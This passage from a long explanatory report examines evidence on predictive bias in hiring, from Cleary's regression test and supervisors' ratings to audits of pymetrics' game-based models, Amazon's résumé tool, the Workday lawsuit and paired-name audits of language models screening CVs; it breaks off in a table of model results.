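Aguinis and colleagues argued in 2010 that Cleary's method could have produced the usual findings even if those findings were wrong. They simulated more than three million combinations of sample size, gap between groups, measurement error and other conditions, with 5,000 samples for each.

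Part of their argument concerns power, the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists. In conditions typical of cognitive tests, with samples of 100 to 1,000 people, studies detected a slope difference 14 per cent of the time when it accounted for 1 per cent of the variation in performance, and 39 per cent of the time when it accounted for 4 per cent. Real studies are often at the bottom of that size range, since reviews put the typical validity study at roughly 70 to 125 people. Unequal group sizes reduce power further, so a study of 80 white and 20 Black workers has about as much power as one with 32 of each.

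Even the Employment Service records were not enough to detect a difference between the groups reliably. The researchers calculated that the comparison, which included 1,212 Black workers, had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the data. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would have required 32,000 Black and 90,000 white workers, as well as much more reliable ratings. The researchers add that small differences can matter. If an employer had used one prediction line for both groups to decide who would perform acceptably, it would have wrongly rejected about 250 of the 1,212 Black workers.

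That number is large because the lines are shallow. At a slope of 0.15, shifting a line by 0.03 standard deviations of performance changes the test score needed to reach a given standard by 0.2 standard deviations, which affects many people near the cut-off. The errors don't always go in the same direction. In the larger set of 6,296 Black workers, by the same calculation, the common line would wrongly accept about 1,134. Low power is a good reason to distrust a small study that found no slope difference, but it isn't evidence that slopes differ, and they barely differed in the larger set.

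The other part of the argument is that Cleary's method finds intercept differences too easily, because test scores contain random error. Suppose true reasoning ability averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and helps people equally at work in both. If 80 per cent of the variation in scores within each group reflects true ability, the best estimate for one person is

estimated ability = group average + 0.8 × (score − group average).

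For someone who scores 55, this gives 56 in group A and 54 in group B. At that score, a member of group B is more likely to have scored above their true level by chance, and a member of group A is more likely to have scored below it. A single regression line for both groups will therefore overpredict group B's performance, even though the test measures both groups equally well.

Larger samples make this problem worse. Aguinis and colleagues calculate that, with a gap of one standard deviation and scores of this reliability, a study of 250 people would find a non-existent intercept difference 12 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. A study of 1,500 would do so 46 per cent of the time.

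"Non-existent" is debatable, however. An employer sees only test scores, and among people with equal scores it really would find slightly weaker performance in group B. But it would be wrong to conclude that the test is biased in group B's favor or that its members make less use of their ability at work.

In *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, Berry and Zhao (2015) replied with a method that avoids the disputed significance test. They calculated the difference between the groups' lines directly from pooled estimates, much as in the rough calculation above, and corrected those estimates for statistical distortions. Cognitive tests still typically overpredicted Black workers' job performance in both simple and complex jobs, whether or not the slopes differed. In *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*, Dahlke (2019)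 also disputed the 2010 conclusions, using college data and simulations.

Berry and Zhao's reply is convincing on the statistical point, and overprediction of Black workers' measured performance is probably real. But their calculation takes the performance measures as given, so any unfairness in those measures carries over into the result.

### The dispute over Hispanic workers

The evidence on Hispanic workers is less settled than the old consensus implied. In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper (2024) report that Berry and others concluded in 2020 that cognitive tests would often underpredict Hispanic applicants' performance. The 2020 analysis covered 305 samples but only 9,917 Hispanic workers, compared with 74,428 white workers. In 2023 Berry, with Sackett and Zhang, used 119 studies of one aptitude test and found overprediction instead,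 though this result depended on which corrections were applied.

The disagreement is largely about how to correct for range restriction, and small changes in the correction can reverse the answer. Suppose the performance gap is 0.20 and the score gap is 0.76. With a validity of 0.2, the test predicts a performance gap of 0.15 and overpredicts Hispanic workers' performance by 0.05. With a validity of 0.3, it predicts a gap of 0.23 and underpredicts their performance by 0.03, so the error is small in either case.

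### When group membership stands in for a missing fact

An intercept difference may also appear because the analyst left something out. Suppose performance depends on both conscientiousness and reasoning:

performance = 0.2 × conscientiousness + 0.3 × reasoning.

Two groups are equally conscientious, but group A scores 0.8 standard deviations higher on reasoning. An analyst who tests only the conscientiousness scale will find that it overpredicts group B's performance by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 standard deviations. Adding the reasoning score removes the difference, which arose because group membership was a proxy for reasoning, not because the conscientiousness scale was flawed.

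Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003), in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, found that adding an omitted predictor often changes the conclusion about group differences. They used US Army data to examine racial differences in how personality scales predicted performance, in 79 combinations of a scale and a performance measure. The usual analysis found an intercept difference in 45 of them and a slope difference in 7. Adding a measure of general ability changed the conclusion about the intercept in 32 cases and about the slope in 3.

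To correct those conclusions, the researchers needed another fact about each soldier, not more soldiers.

The missing fact may have nothing to do with the applicant, though. If the parcel company assigns group B to the depots with the oldest vans, workers in group B will get lower ratings than their test scores predict. A model that can infer who belongs to group B will then count the effect of the company's unequal treatment as a weakness in the applicant.

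Omitted variables are also a reason to test a whole selection system rather than its parts. Employers and colleges often add several scores together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (Dahlke and Sackett, 2022) therefore analysed combined scores, using data from the College Board, which runs the SAT. Dahlke and Sackett concluded that prediction differences are small and that the familiar pattern of overprediction for minority students holds across colleges. The College Board funded the work, and Sackett has consulted for it.

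Aguinis and Culpepper analysed College Board data with a similar combination of high-school grades and SAT scores. They compared three models for predicting first-year college grades: one line for everyone, lines with different intercepts for each group, and lines that also had different slopes. The model with different intercepts and slopes predicted grades best in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 comparisons of Latino and white students.

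The two results are easier to reconcile than the tone of the debate suggests. Aguinis and Culpepper show that separate regression lines for each group fit better than a single line, which can be true even when the lines are close together. Dahlke and Sackett measured how far apart the lines are. However, both studies concern college grades, and students choose courses of differing difficulty, which has no close parallel in most jobs.

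### What follows for rules about data

If one regression line fits every group, adding records from an underrepresented group makes the estimated line more precise but hardly moves it, so the employer will select almost the same people.

If only the intercepts differ, adding records from group B moves the common line towards group B's. In the parcel company's example, raising group B's share of the file from 20 to 50 per cent lowers the prediction for a score of 50 from about 4.4 to 4.3, closer to group B's actual 4.1 and further from group A's 4.5. But the order of the applicants stays the same. A model that could infer group membership would learn a separate line for each group and rank members of group B below members of group A with the same score. More data on an overpredicted group could then make the model more accurate and reduce the group's selection rate.

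Representation matters most when slopes differ. Suppose performance depends on a reasoning test and a practical exercise, but their importance differs by group.

| | Weight on reasoning | Weight on the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for group A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Correct for group B | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Common model, 80% A and 20% B | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Common model, 50% A and 50% B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

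These common weights assume that the two scores are unrelated and equally spread out in both groups. A member of group B who is average at reasoning and one standard deviation above average on the exercise should receive a score of 0.40. The model trained on the unbalanced file gives 0.16, and the one trained on the balanced file gives 0.25. Only a model with separate weights for each group would get the score right, and it would need data on enough members of group B to estimate their weights.

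Detecting a difference in validity between groups takes far more people than most employers have. A study needs about 660 people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a test has a validity of 0.30 in one group and 0.15 in the other, assuming that scores and ratings are equally spread out in both. The parcel company has ratings for 88 men and 12 women.

For cognitive tests and Black and white American workers, the evidence favours roughly parallel regression lines with a modest intercept difference. A shortage of Black workers in validity studies is therefore unlikely to explain much of these tests' adverse impact. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* reports an exception among 972 employees at a garment manufacturer, where an aptitude test predicted objective measures of performance better for Black workers than for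 white ones. A common cut-off would have underpredicted Black applicants' performance. The study covered only one employer, but its performance measures didn't depend on supervisors' opinions.

There is less evidence on Hispanic workers and on non-cognitive tests. None of the studies described here compared older with younger workers, or disabled with non-disabled workers. The results for tests also don't transfer easily to CVs. Slopes are more likely to differ between groups for features such as career gaps and foreign qualifications, so the case for representative data is probably stronger for a CV-screening model than for a reasoning test.

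### Whether supervisors' ratings are fair

Most of this research assumes that its measure of job performance, usually a supervisor's rating, is accurate. One way to check the ratings for prejudice is to compare the racial gap in ratings with the gap in objective measures such as output, absences or job knowledge test scores.

Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986), in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, found 53 samples with both job ratings and objective performance measures for the same employees. According to McKay and McDaniel's summary of that study, the Black–white gap was 0.20 standard deviations in the ratings and 0.21 in the objective measures. In their own larger analysis, the gaps were 0.28 and 0.22. Chung-Yan and Cronshaw (2002) found a much bigger difference between the two kinds of measure, with a gap of 0.30 in ratings and 0.12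 in objective measures.

Overall averages can mislead because they mix different aspects of performance. If supervisors rate teamwork while the objective measure is a knowledge test, the gaps between groups could differ on the two measures without any prejudice from supervisors. Roth and colleagues compared ratings and objective measures of the same aspect of work.

| Aspect of work | Black–white gap in ratings | Black–white gap in objective measures |
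|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Quality | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Job knowledge | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Absence | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The gap was smaller in the ratings each time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervisors' prejudice creates most of the measured difference. But some of these figures come from only three or four samples. McKay and McDaniel found the opposite for work samples. Among single-item measures, the gap was 0.52 when a person judged the result and 0.39 when the scoring was objective.

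Objective measures can be unfair too. McKay and McDaniel give the example of police forces that assigned Black and white officers to areas with different crime rates. Counting arrests would be objective, but it would partly measure where the force had sent each officer. Job knowledge tests also show some of the same large gaps between groups as the selection tests they might help to check.

Equal average gaps can also hide many wrong individual ratings if the errors cancel out. Some supervisors may rate Black workers too low out of prejudice, while others rate them too high because they worry about being sued.

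### The race of the rater

Studies that record the supervisor's race give more reason for concern. In a 1985 analysis that McKay and McDaniel summarise, Kraiger and Ford found that white raters scored white workers 0.37 standard deviations higher than Black workers, while Black raters scored Black workers 0.45 standard deviations higher than white workers.

At least one set of raters must have been wrong on average, unless they were judging very different workers. The study can't show which. It combined results from workplaces and laboratory experiments, and only 14 samples had Black raters, compared with 74 that had white ones. It is also more than forty years old, and McKay and McDaniel found too few newer studies with Black raters to repeat the analysis.

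Even so, the possible bias is large compared with the overprediction of Black workers' performance, which the rough calculation above put at 0.14 standard deviations. If supervisors underrated Black workers by that much, bias in the ratings would account for the whole effect. With McKay and McDaniel's corrected gap for objective measures, 0.27, the same calculation gives an overprediction of only 0.03, although the test's validity might also differ for those measures.

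Ratings may even measure different things in different groups. Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, pooled 25 studies and found that ratings correlated more strongly with measured work performance for Black workers than for white workers. Perhaps supervisors gave white workers more credit for things other than their work, such as being easy to get along with. If so, a model trained on these ratings would learn to predict a mixture of job performance and personal liking that differs by race.

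Other evidence points towards real differences in performance. Waldman and Avolio found in 1991 that the racial gap in ratings largely disappeared among workers with similar cognitive test scores, education and experience. If supervisors had marked down every Black worker, the gap should have remained. But this argument assumes the test was fair, since a test that understated Black workers' ability would make unfair ratings look justified.

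### The bias that Cleary's test cannot find

Cleary's test compares a score with a performance measure, so it can reveal only a mismatch between them. Suppose groups A and B are equally good at the job. Group A averages 60 on the test and 5.0 in the ratings, and its line is

rating = 2 + 0.05 × score.

Now suppose the test can understate group B's ability by 10 points, and supervisors can underrate its work by half a point.

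| Where the bias is | Group B's average score | Rating that the line predicts | Group B's average rating | Result of Cleary's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60 | 5.0 | 5.0 | No difference |
| Test only | 50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Underprediction |
| Ratings only | 60 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Overprediction |
| Test and ratings | 50 | 4.5 | 4.5 | No difference |

If the test and the job ratings are equally biased, the result is the same as if neither were. If only the ratings are biased, the test appears to favour the group that supervisors treat unfairly. Collecting more records from group B wouldn't help determine whether the test or the ratings were biased.

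The same bias could affect both the test and the managers' ratings. If the test gives higher scores for a way of speaking that managers also like, it will predict their ratings well for everyone, even if that way of speaking has no effect on how a depot runs. To detect this bias, the company would need a measure that doesn't depend on managers' tastes, such as late deliveries, adjusted for the difficulty of each depot's routes.

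Psychologists also use a standard called measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same underlying ability have the same expected score, whatever their group. It concerns the test alone, so biased ratings can't distort it. But a test can meet this standard and still fail Cleary's, as in the example of the lucky and unlucky scores of 55. An auditor who reports that a test is "unbiased" therefore has to say which standard it met.

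### Models that predict recruiters' decisions

Findings about performance ratings don't apply to the many screening models that, like the parcel company's, predict recruiters' decisions. A supervisor has watched an employee work for months, while a recruiter may have looked at a CV for a minute, with the applicant's name at the top. The experiments with otherwise identical applications found racial discrimination at that stage.

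A vendor could still run Cleary's calculation on such a model, using recruiters' decisions instead of job performance. But if recruiters held women to a higher standard, a model that had learned to do the same would pass the test.

Research on differential prediction is more relevant to models that learn from performance ratings, like the one for teaching applicants. To apply Cleary's test, the parcel company would have to compare its model's scores with managers' later ratings, which it has only for the people it hired.

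## Records of deployed screening systems

Studies of job performance can follow only the people an employer hired. A vendor's records cover everyone who applied and show whom the software passed, but outsiders seldom see them. The Brookings article surveyed the public statements of 18 vendors and found that the industry rarely discloses its methods or how it tries to avoid bias.

The largest exception is pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. It gave university researchers the records of 4.2 million applications submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers published their analysis in 2026 as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Under their agreement, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not block or edit the findings.

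### How pymetrics built its models

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. The software turned how each person played into features for the models. The models did not use résumés or names, which excluded the usual résumé proxies for protected characteristics.

For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played its games from how people randomly drawn from its database played them. The client helped choose the employees. The label therefore indicated, in effect, whether someone played like the client's current staff. The models recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average 58 per cent of a position's applicants.

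In this design, the composition of the data and the label are hard to separate, because being one of the chosen employees is the label. Suppose the parcel company asks 50 of its supervisors to play, 44 men and 6 women, in line with its past hiring. One game detects a cautious style, which 40 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women show and which makes no difference to the job. Then

share of cautious players among the staff = (44 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.6) ÷ 50 = 42 per cent.

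In a comparison group with equal numbers of women and men, 50 per cent of players are cautious. The model learns to rate cautious players as less similar to supervisors. If it passed only players who were not cautious, 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women would pass, an impact ratio of 0.67.

With 25 men and 25 women among the staff examples, the share of cautious players would be 50 per cent in both groups, and the model would give caution no weight. Balancing the data would solve this problem completely, and a sample that represented the company's actual staff would bring it back. But balance would not be enough if interviewers had preferred bold women. If only 40 per cent of the women they hired were cautious, a balanced set of staff would still contain a smaller share of cautious players than the comparison group.

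### Who passed

When the researchers pooled all the positions, every racial group met the four-fifths rule. They then tested each position separately, as employers are meant to do for their own jobs under American guidelines. They left out groups with fewer than 30 applicants who had given their race, and counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

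| Group | Pass rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to white pass rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

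The counts in the table are corrected for the false alarms expected when running hundreds of tests. The correction aims to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of the positions flagged, or roughly 4 of the 82 for Black applicants. Without it, 136 positions (17.6 per cent) are flagged for Black applicants. A regulator investigating a single employer might well use the uncorrected test.

The researchers calculated that 11,513 more applications from Black people would have succeeded in the flagged positions if Black applicants had passed at the same rate as the most successful group. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, so the average gap was about 29 percentage points. If the most successful group passed at 70 per cent, for example, Black applicants passed at about 41 per cent, a ratio of 0.59. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, an average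 gap of about 25 points.

After the correction, adverse impact against Black applicants varied by occupation, appearing in 8 of the 48 computing and mathematical positions and 2 of the 64 sales positions. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. Combining race and sex showed a heavier burden on Black women, with about 44 per cent of their applications going to positions that had adverse impact against them.

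Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, gives the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions as 26 per cent, but that figure counts applications. Counted by person, the share was 31 per cent, because some people applied more than once. The summary's claim that these tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence, because the records contain no comparison with how the same employers would have chosen without the software. Their choices might have been more biased.

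### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI illustrates the effect of pooling results across jobs with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns can cancel out in the pooled results.

| Position | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Black pass rate ÷ white pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 560 of 800 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.17 |
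| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.03 |

The vendor's favorable treatment of warehouse workers does not help a Black applicant for the finance job. But an auditor who saw only the bottom row would find no problem, and New York's guidance on its audit law appears to let auditors combine data from several employers in this way.

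Pooling also hides disparities in training data. A vendor could show that its whole database matches the population of job seekers even though the records used to train one client's model come almost entirely from one group. For a rule like Article 10 to be useful here, the vendor would have to show that the training data is representative for each model and each kind of job.

### The audit that pymetrics passed

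The disparities are surprising because pymetrics tested its models for adverse impact before clients used them. In 2020 it hired computer scientists at Northeastern University to check whether it ran these tests properly. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) reports the results.

The company's data scientists looked for the combination of game features that best predicted who was a successful employee while minimizing the difference between groups. They then tested the model on a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000, who had volunteered their race and sex. The company built this set to contain equal proportions from each protected group. Its policy allowed a model to be used only if, at two different cut-offs, the lowest group's pass rate was at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If no model qualified, staff went back to the client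 to reconsider which employees to use as examples.

The auditors read the source code and tried to get a biased model past the test by altering the employee data. They imitated a client that supplied data on homogeneous staff, or one that made up its data. Each time, either the software still found an acceptable model or the test flagged the problem. The auditors also confirmed that training did not use race or sex. A data scientist could in principle have uploaded an untested model, but a second data scientist had to review the work against a checklist of more than 100 questions.

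pymetrics passed the audit, but the audit's scope was fairly narrow. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness and not to examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not assess whether the games predicted job performance. They had code from seven completed projects but full data from only one. pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-authored the paper. The payment is less worrying because the university received it before the auditors delivered their findings, and the auditors kept control over what they reported.

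Engler (2021), in *We're using AI more and more for hiring*, examined early audits of this kind and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own". The later records support that view, though they contain no sign that the auditors made a mistake. The auditors checked whether the company ran its test correctly, but applicants needed to know what happened after the test.

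### Why models that passed could still fail

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* gives the most support to the explanation that nobody had noticed the disparities because results were pooled across positions. Employees of pymetrics had earlier published combined results for many positions and found nothing that called for scrutiny. The new study found the same when it pooled the data, but it found disparities when it analyzed the positions separately.

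But pooling cannot explain why individual models failed after passing the company's test, because pymetrics tested each model separately. Small samples don't explain much of it either. The 82 flagged positions received an average of nearly 490 applications from Black people, although some received far fewer. Comparing each group with whichever group did best makes chance gaps somewhat more likely, but chance would rarely produce gaps averaging 29 points in samples of that size.

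A more likely reason is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the test group. Suppose a model passes 80 per cent of people who play quickly and 20 per cent of those who play slowly. In the test group, half of the Black players and half of the white players are quick, so 50 per cent of each pass. An employer then recruits for a finance job at a few universities, which brings in many young white applicants. Most of its Black applicants are older and come from a jobs website.

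| | Quick players | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants for the finance job | 75% | 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% |
| Black applicants for the finance job | 40% | 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 20% = 44% |

The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.68, although the model has not changed.

Wilson and colleagues could not directly check whether the test group resembled the people who would apply, and they warned that the bias tests might be flawed if it did not. Everyone in the group had previously applied through pymetrics, so the group reflected the company's earlier clients, jobs and locations. The company provided some reassurance, including evidence that people from 191 countries had played its games and that its models covered 16 of 23 major occupational groups. But variety across the whole database doesn't ensure that the test group resembled the applicants for a particular job in a particular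 city.

The researchers counted 555 models for the 1,746 positions, an average of about three positions per model, and 42 models served positions at more than one employer. A test group that matched the applicants for one position might not match the applicants for another position served by the same model.

Nobody has confirmed this explanation by comparing the test groups with the later applicants. Some clients also had non-standard models. In one project the auditors saw, the client had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test, and the auditors said their conclusions did not cover customised work. Clients could also choose their own cut-offs, whereas the 2026 study applied the same one everywhere, on pymetrics' advice.

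If the explanation is right, it is good evidence for one part of the European rule, Article 10's requirement that test data suit the applicants for each job. The test group had equal numbers from each group but did not represent each job's applicants. Tests on suitable data would probably have exposed many of the 82 cases. A vendor could still have used equal numbers from each group while drawing them from people who had applied for similar jobs.

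A new position, however, has no applicants yet, so Wilson and colleagues relied partly on pymetrics' promise to retest models on real applicants and replace any that failed. Their audit did not cover that retesting. The 2026 study does not establish how many of the flagged models the company had caught and withdrawn, so the promise may have worked in some cases, but only after people had applied and lost their chance.

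### What the records leave open

Race was missing for 60 per cent of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. As a result, the researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. The 10.6 per cent is a share of those 772, and the rate in the other positions could be higher or lower. The researchers expect that more people were affected than they counted, because the count omits some Black and Asian applicants and many positions were not analysed.

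The researchers also had no data on how well anyone would have done the job or how well the models predicted this, so some of the disparities might survive a legal challenge. They could not see how pymetrics had developed the models, so they could not tell whether equally good models with smaller disparities were available.

The records can't show what caused the disparities in the 82 positions, because different causes could lead to the same impact ratio. The employee examples may have included too few Black staff. Employers may have relied on biased managers' ratings to choose their examples of good employees. Or looking for people who resemble current staff may have been the wrong aim for a job that people with different styles of thinking can do equally well.

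The models always give the same score for the same gameplay, so researchers can score past applicants with models that never assessed them. The 2026 study did this with 939 people and 495 models, for a different purpose. With the original training files, researchers could also rebuild a model using a more balanced set of employees, rescore the same applicants, and measure how far the gap closed. This would isolate the effect of the training data's composition, which neither the audit nor the outcome records could do.

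The 939-person exercise was meant to study people whom the software repeatedly rejected. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a player's results for 330 days, so an applicant who played in an unusual way was assessed on the same results at one employer after another. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 42 per cent would have left about 3 per cent without one. Yet each of the 939 people would have got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every position.

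If the vendor's games put members of a group at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the work, those applicants may face the same disadvantage at every employer that uses the vendor. Checking each model's training data would miss this, because the models have the games in common.

### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known story about biased hiring software concerns a tool that Amazon abandoned. In October 2018 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the project, that the company had trained models to rate résumés on those it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure that the models would not penalize other terms associated with women, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The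 company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so there is no data on how it affected real applicants.

The shortage of women in the data may not have been enough by itself to bias the model against women, although people often cite the story as proof that such shortages cause bias. Suppose a company trains a model on 900 résumés from men and 100 from women, each labelled by whether the company hired the person. If it hired 10 per cent of each group, the word "women's" would not be correlated with the label, so training would not lead the model to penalise the word. If it hired 10 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women, the word would predict rejection, and adding 800 women's résumés with the same 5 per cent hiring rate would make that prediction more reliable.

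A balanced sample would have helped more if the models had learned what successful employees' résumés had in common, as pymetrics' models did with gameplay. A word that appears mainly on women's résumés would then be rare among a mostly male staff and would count against anyone who used it. Adding more women to the examples would directly reduce that penalty. The public account of Amazon's tool doesn't make clear which kind of label the engineers used, so we can't tell from it whether representative data would have fixed the problem.

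### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* may produce more records, but so far it has produced mainly allegations. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claimed that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. No court has found that the algorithm discriminated against him.

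The rulings so far concern who may sue and under which laws. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, provisionally allowed applicants to bring the age claim together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to throw out the claims under California law because Workday's headquarters in the state gave them a sufficient basis, Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported. Neither decision required the court to decide whether the software treats any group worse.

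The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to deny that request and to break up the existing group for the age claims. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings.

Workday argues that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of the people in the age group. It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. If so, a court or regulator would have to examine each feature separately to determine whether its training data were representative.

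Workday also cites the plaintiffs' statements as a sign that its AI made no difference. The statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because people join such a lawsuit after failing to get jobs. Their statements would describe rejection from both sets of employers even if the software had doubled the rejection rate at those using the feature. A better test would compare each group's pass rate among all applicants at employers with and without the features, adjusting for differences in the jobs.

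Such a test may be difficult to run for age. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is only Workday's account of the evidence, but if ages are missing, they would create the same difficulty as missing race did in the pymetrics records.

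### Identical CVs with different scores

In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, by setting up accounts and applying for invented jobs. According to the group's *Humanless Resources?*, the testers created ten identical listings for a technologist and sent the same CV to each. They then sent ten copies of that CV to a single listing, and repeated both tests for a legal officer.

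Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to change the outcome from an interview to a rejection. Both also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description than to human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of the candidate's university and employers.

The tests did not vary anyone's race, sex or age, so they are not evidence of discrimination against a group. Over many applications, purely random variation in scores should not lower one group's selection rate more than another's. It is still unfair to a person who loses an interview because of it, and an auditor who scores each CV only once could mistake it for a difference between groups.

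The preference for AI-written CVs could matter more. If older applicants were less likely to use ChatGPT, the platforms would pass fewer of them, regardless of their experience. Privacy International did not test whether this happens. Counting the older people in a vendor's own files could not rule it out either, especially if the vendor relies on another company's model. Talenteria says it uses ChatGPT for initial screening, and a vendor that does this has little control over the text the model was trained on.

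## Audits of language models that screen résumés

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, much of it from the web. Its developer then tunes it to follow instructions, using example conversations and ratings of its answers. An employer can give the model a job advert and a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant, without supplying any hiring records. In that case, there is no set of past applicants in which to check the share of women. Researchers have mostly studied these models from the outside, using a method that economists developed to test human recruiters.

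### What a paired audit can find

A paired audit gives the model two copies of the same CV that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name. Suppose the parcel company tests a language model on 1,000 CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Pairs that get the same answer twice cancel out, so

gap = (pairs in which only the man passes − pairs in which only the woman passes) ÷ all pairs.

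If only the man passes in 60 of 1,000 pairs and only the woman passes in 40, the gap is 2 percentage points in favour of men. The qualifications in each pair are identical, so if there are enough pairs to rule out chance, the names must have caused the gap, which is a clear case of disparate treatment. The audit needs no labels from recruiters, so their prejudice can't distort the result.

A paired audit can't detect a rule that applies to everyone but affects one group more. Suppose the model rejects every applicant with a career gap of over a year and passes everyone else, and that 10 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have such a gap. Changing the name on a résumé never changes the model's decision, so the audit finds no difference. But 90 per cent of the men pass and 60 per cent of the women do, which is an impact ratio of 0.67.

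Something similar seems to happen with real applications. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had nine general-purpose models score about 10,000 applications from 2023 and 2024, and counted scores at or above each model's median as a pass. Even though names and contact details had been removed, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model, and was below four-fifths for eight of the nine.

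GPT-4o passed 77 per cent of Asian applicants, 69 per cent of white applicants, 66 per cent of Black applicants and 59 per cent of Native American applicants. Its ratio of 0.77 is the Native American pass rate divided by the Asian pass rate, while the ratio of Black to white pass rates was 0.96. The ratios don't adjust for differences in qualifications or in the jobs people applied for. All four researchers worked for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they reported a ratio of 0.96 for the company's own model. They judged accuracy by whether employers had interviewed or hired the applicant, which favours a model trained on hiring data.

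The University of Melbourne's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* describes research there which found that models could identify gender from a CV without names or pronouns, and that women's CVs used more verbs such as "assist" and "learn". A paired audit that changes only the name doesn't measure the effect of those verbs.

### From favouring White names to favouring Black ones

Some early audits found the bias that people expected. In 2024 two researchers at the University of Washington tested three open models that convert résumés and a job listing into lists of numbers, then rank the résumés by how closely they match the listing. The models mostly favoured résumés with names associated with white people. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that the discrimination was worst for Black men. Previous tests of ChatGPT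 had been small, some using a single résumé or four job listings, according to the University of Washington (2024).

Other results from that time showed the opposite gender bias. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found bias against men when models scored résumés. A later experiment, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, found that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

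Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models the same test. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 American adverts for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. The model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview. The researchers set each model to always choose its most likely answer, to keep random variation out of the results.

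With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White name got a "yes" in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Economists had found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Every newer model either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap.

| Model | Released | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
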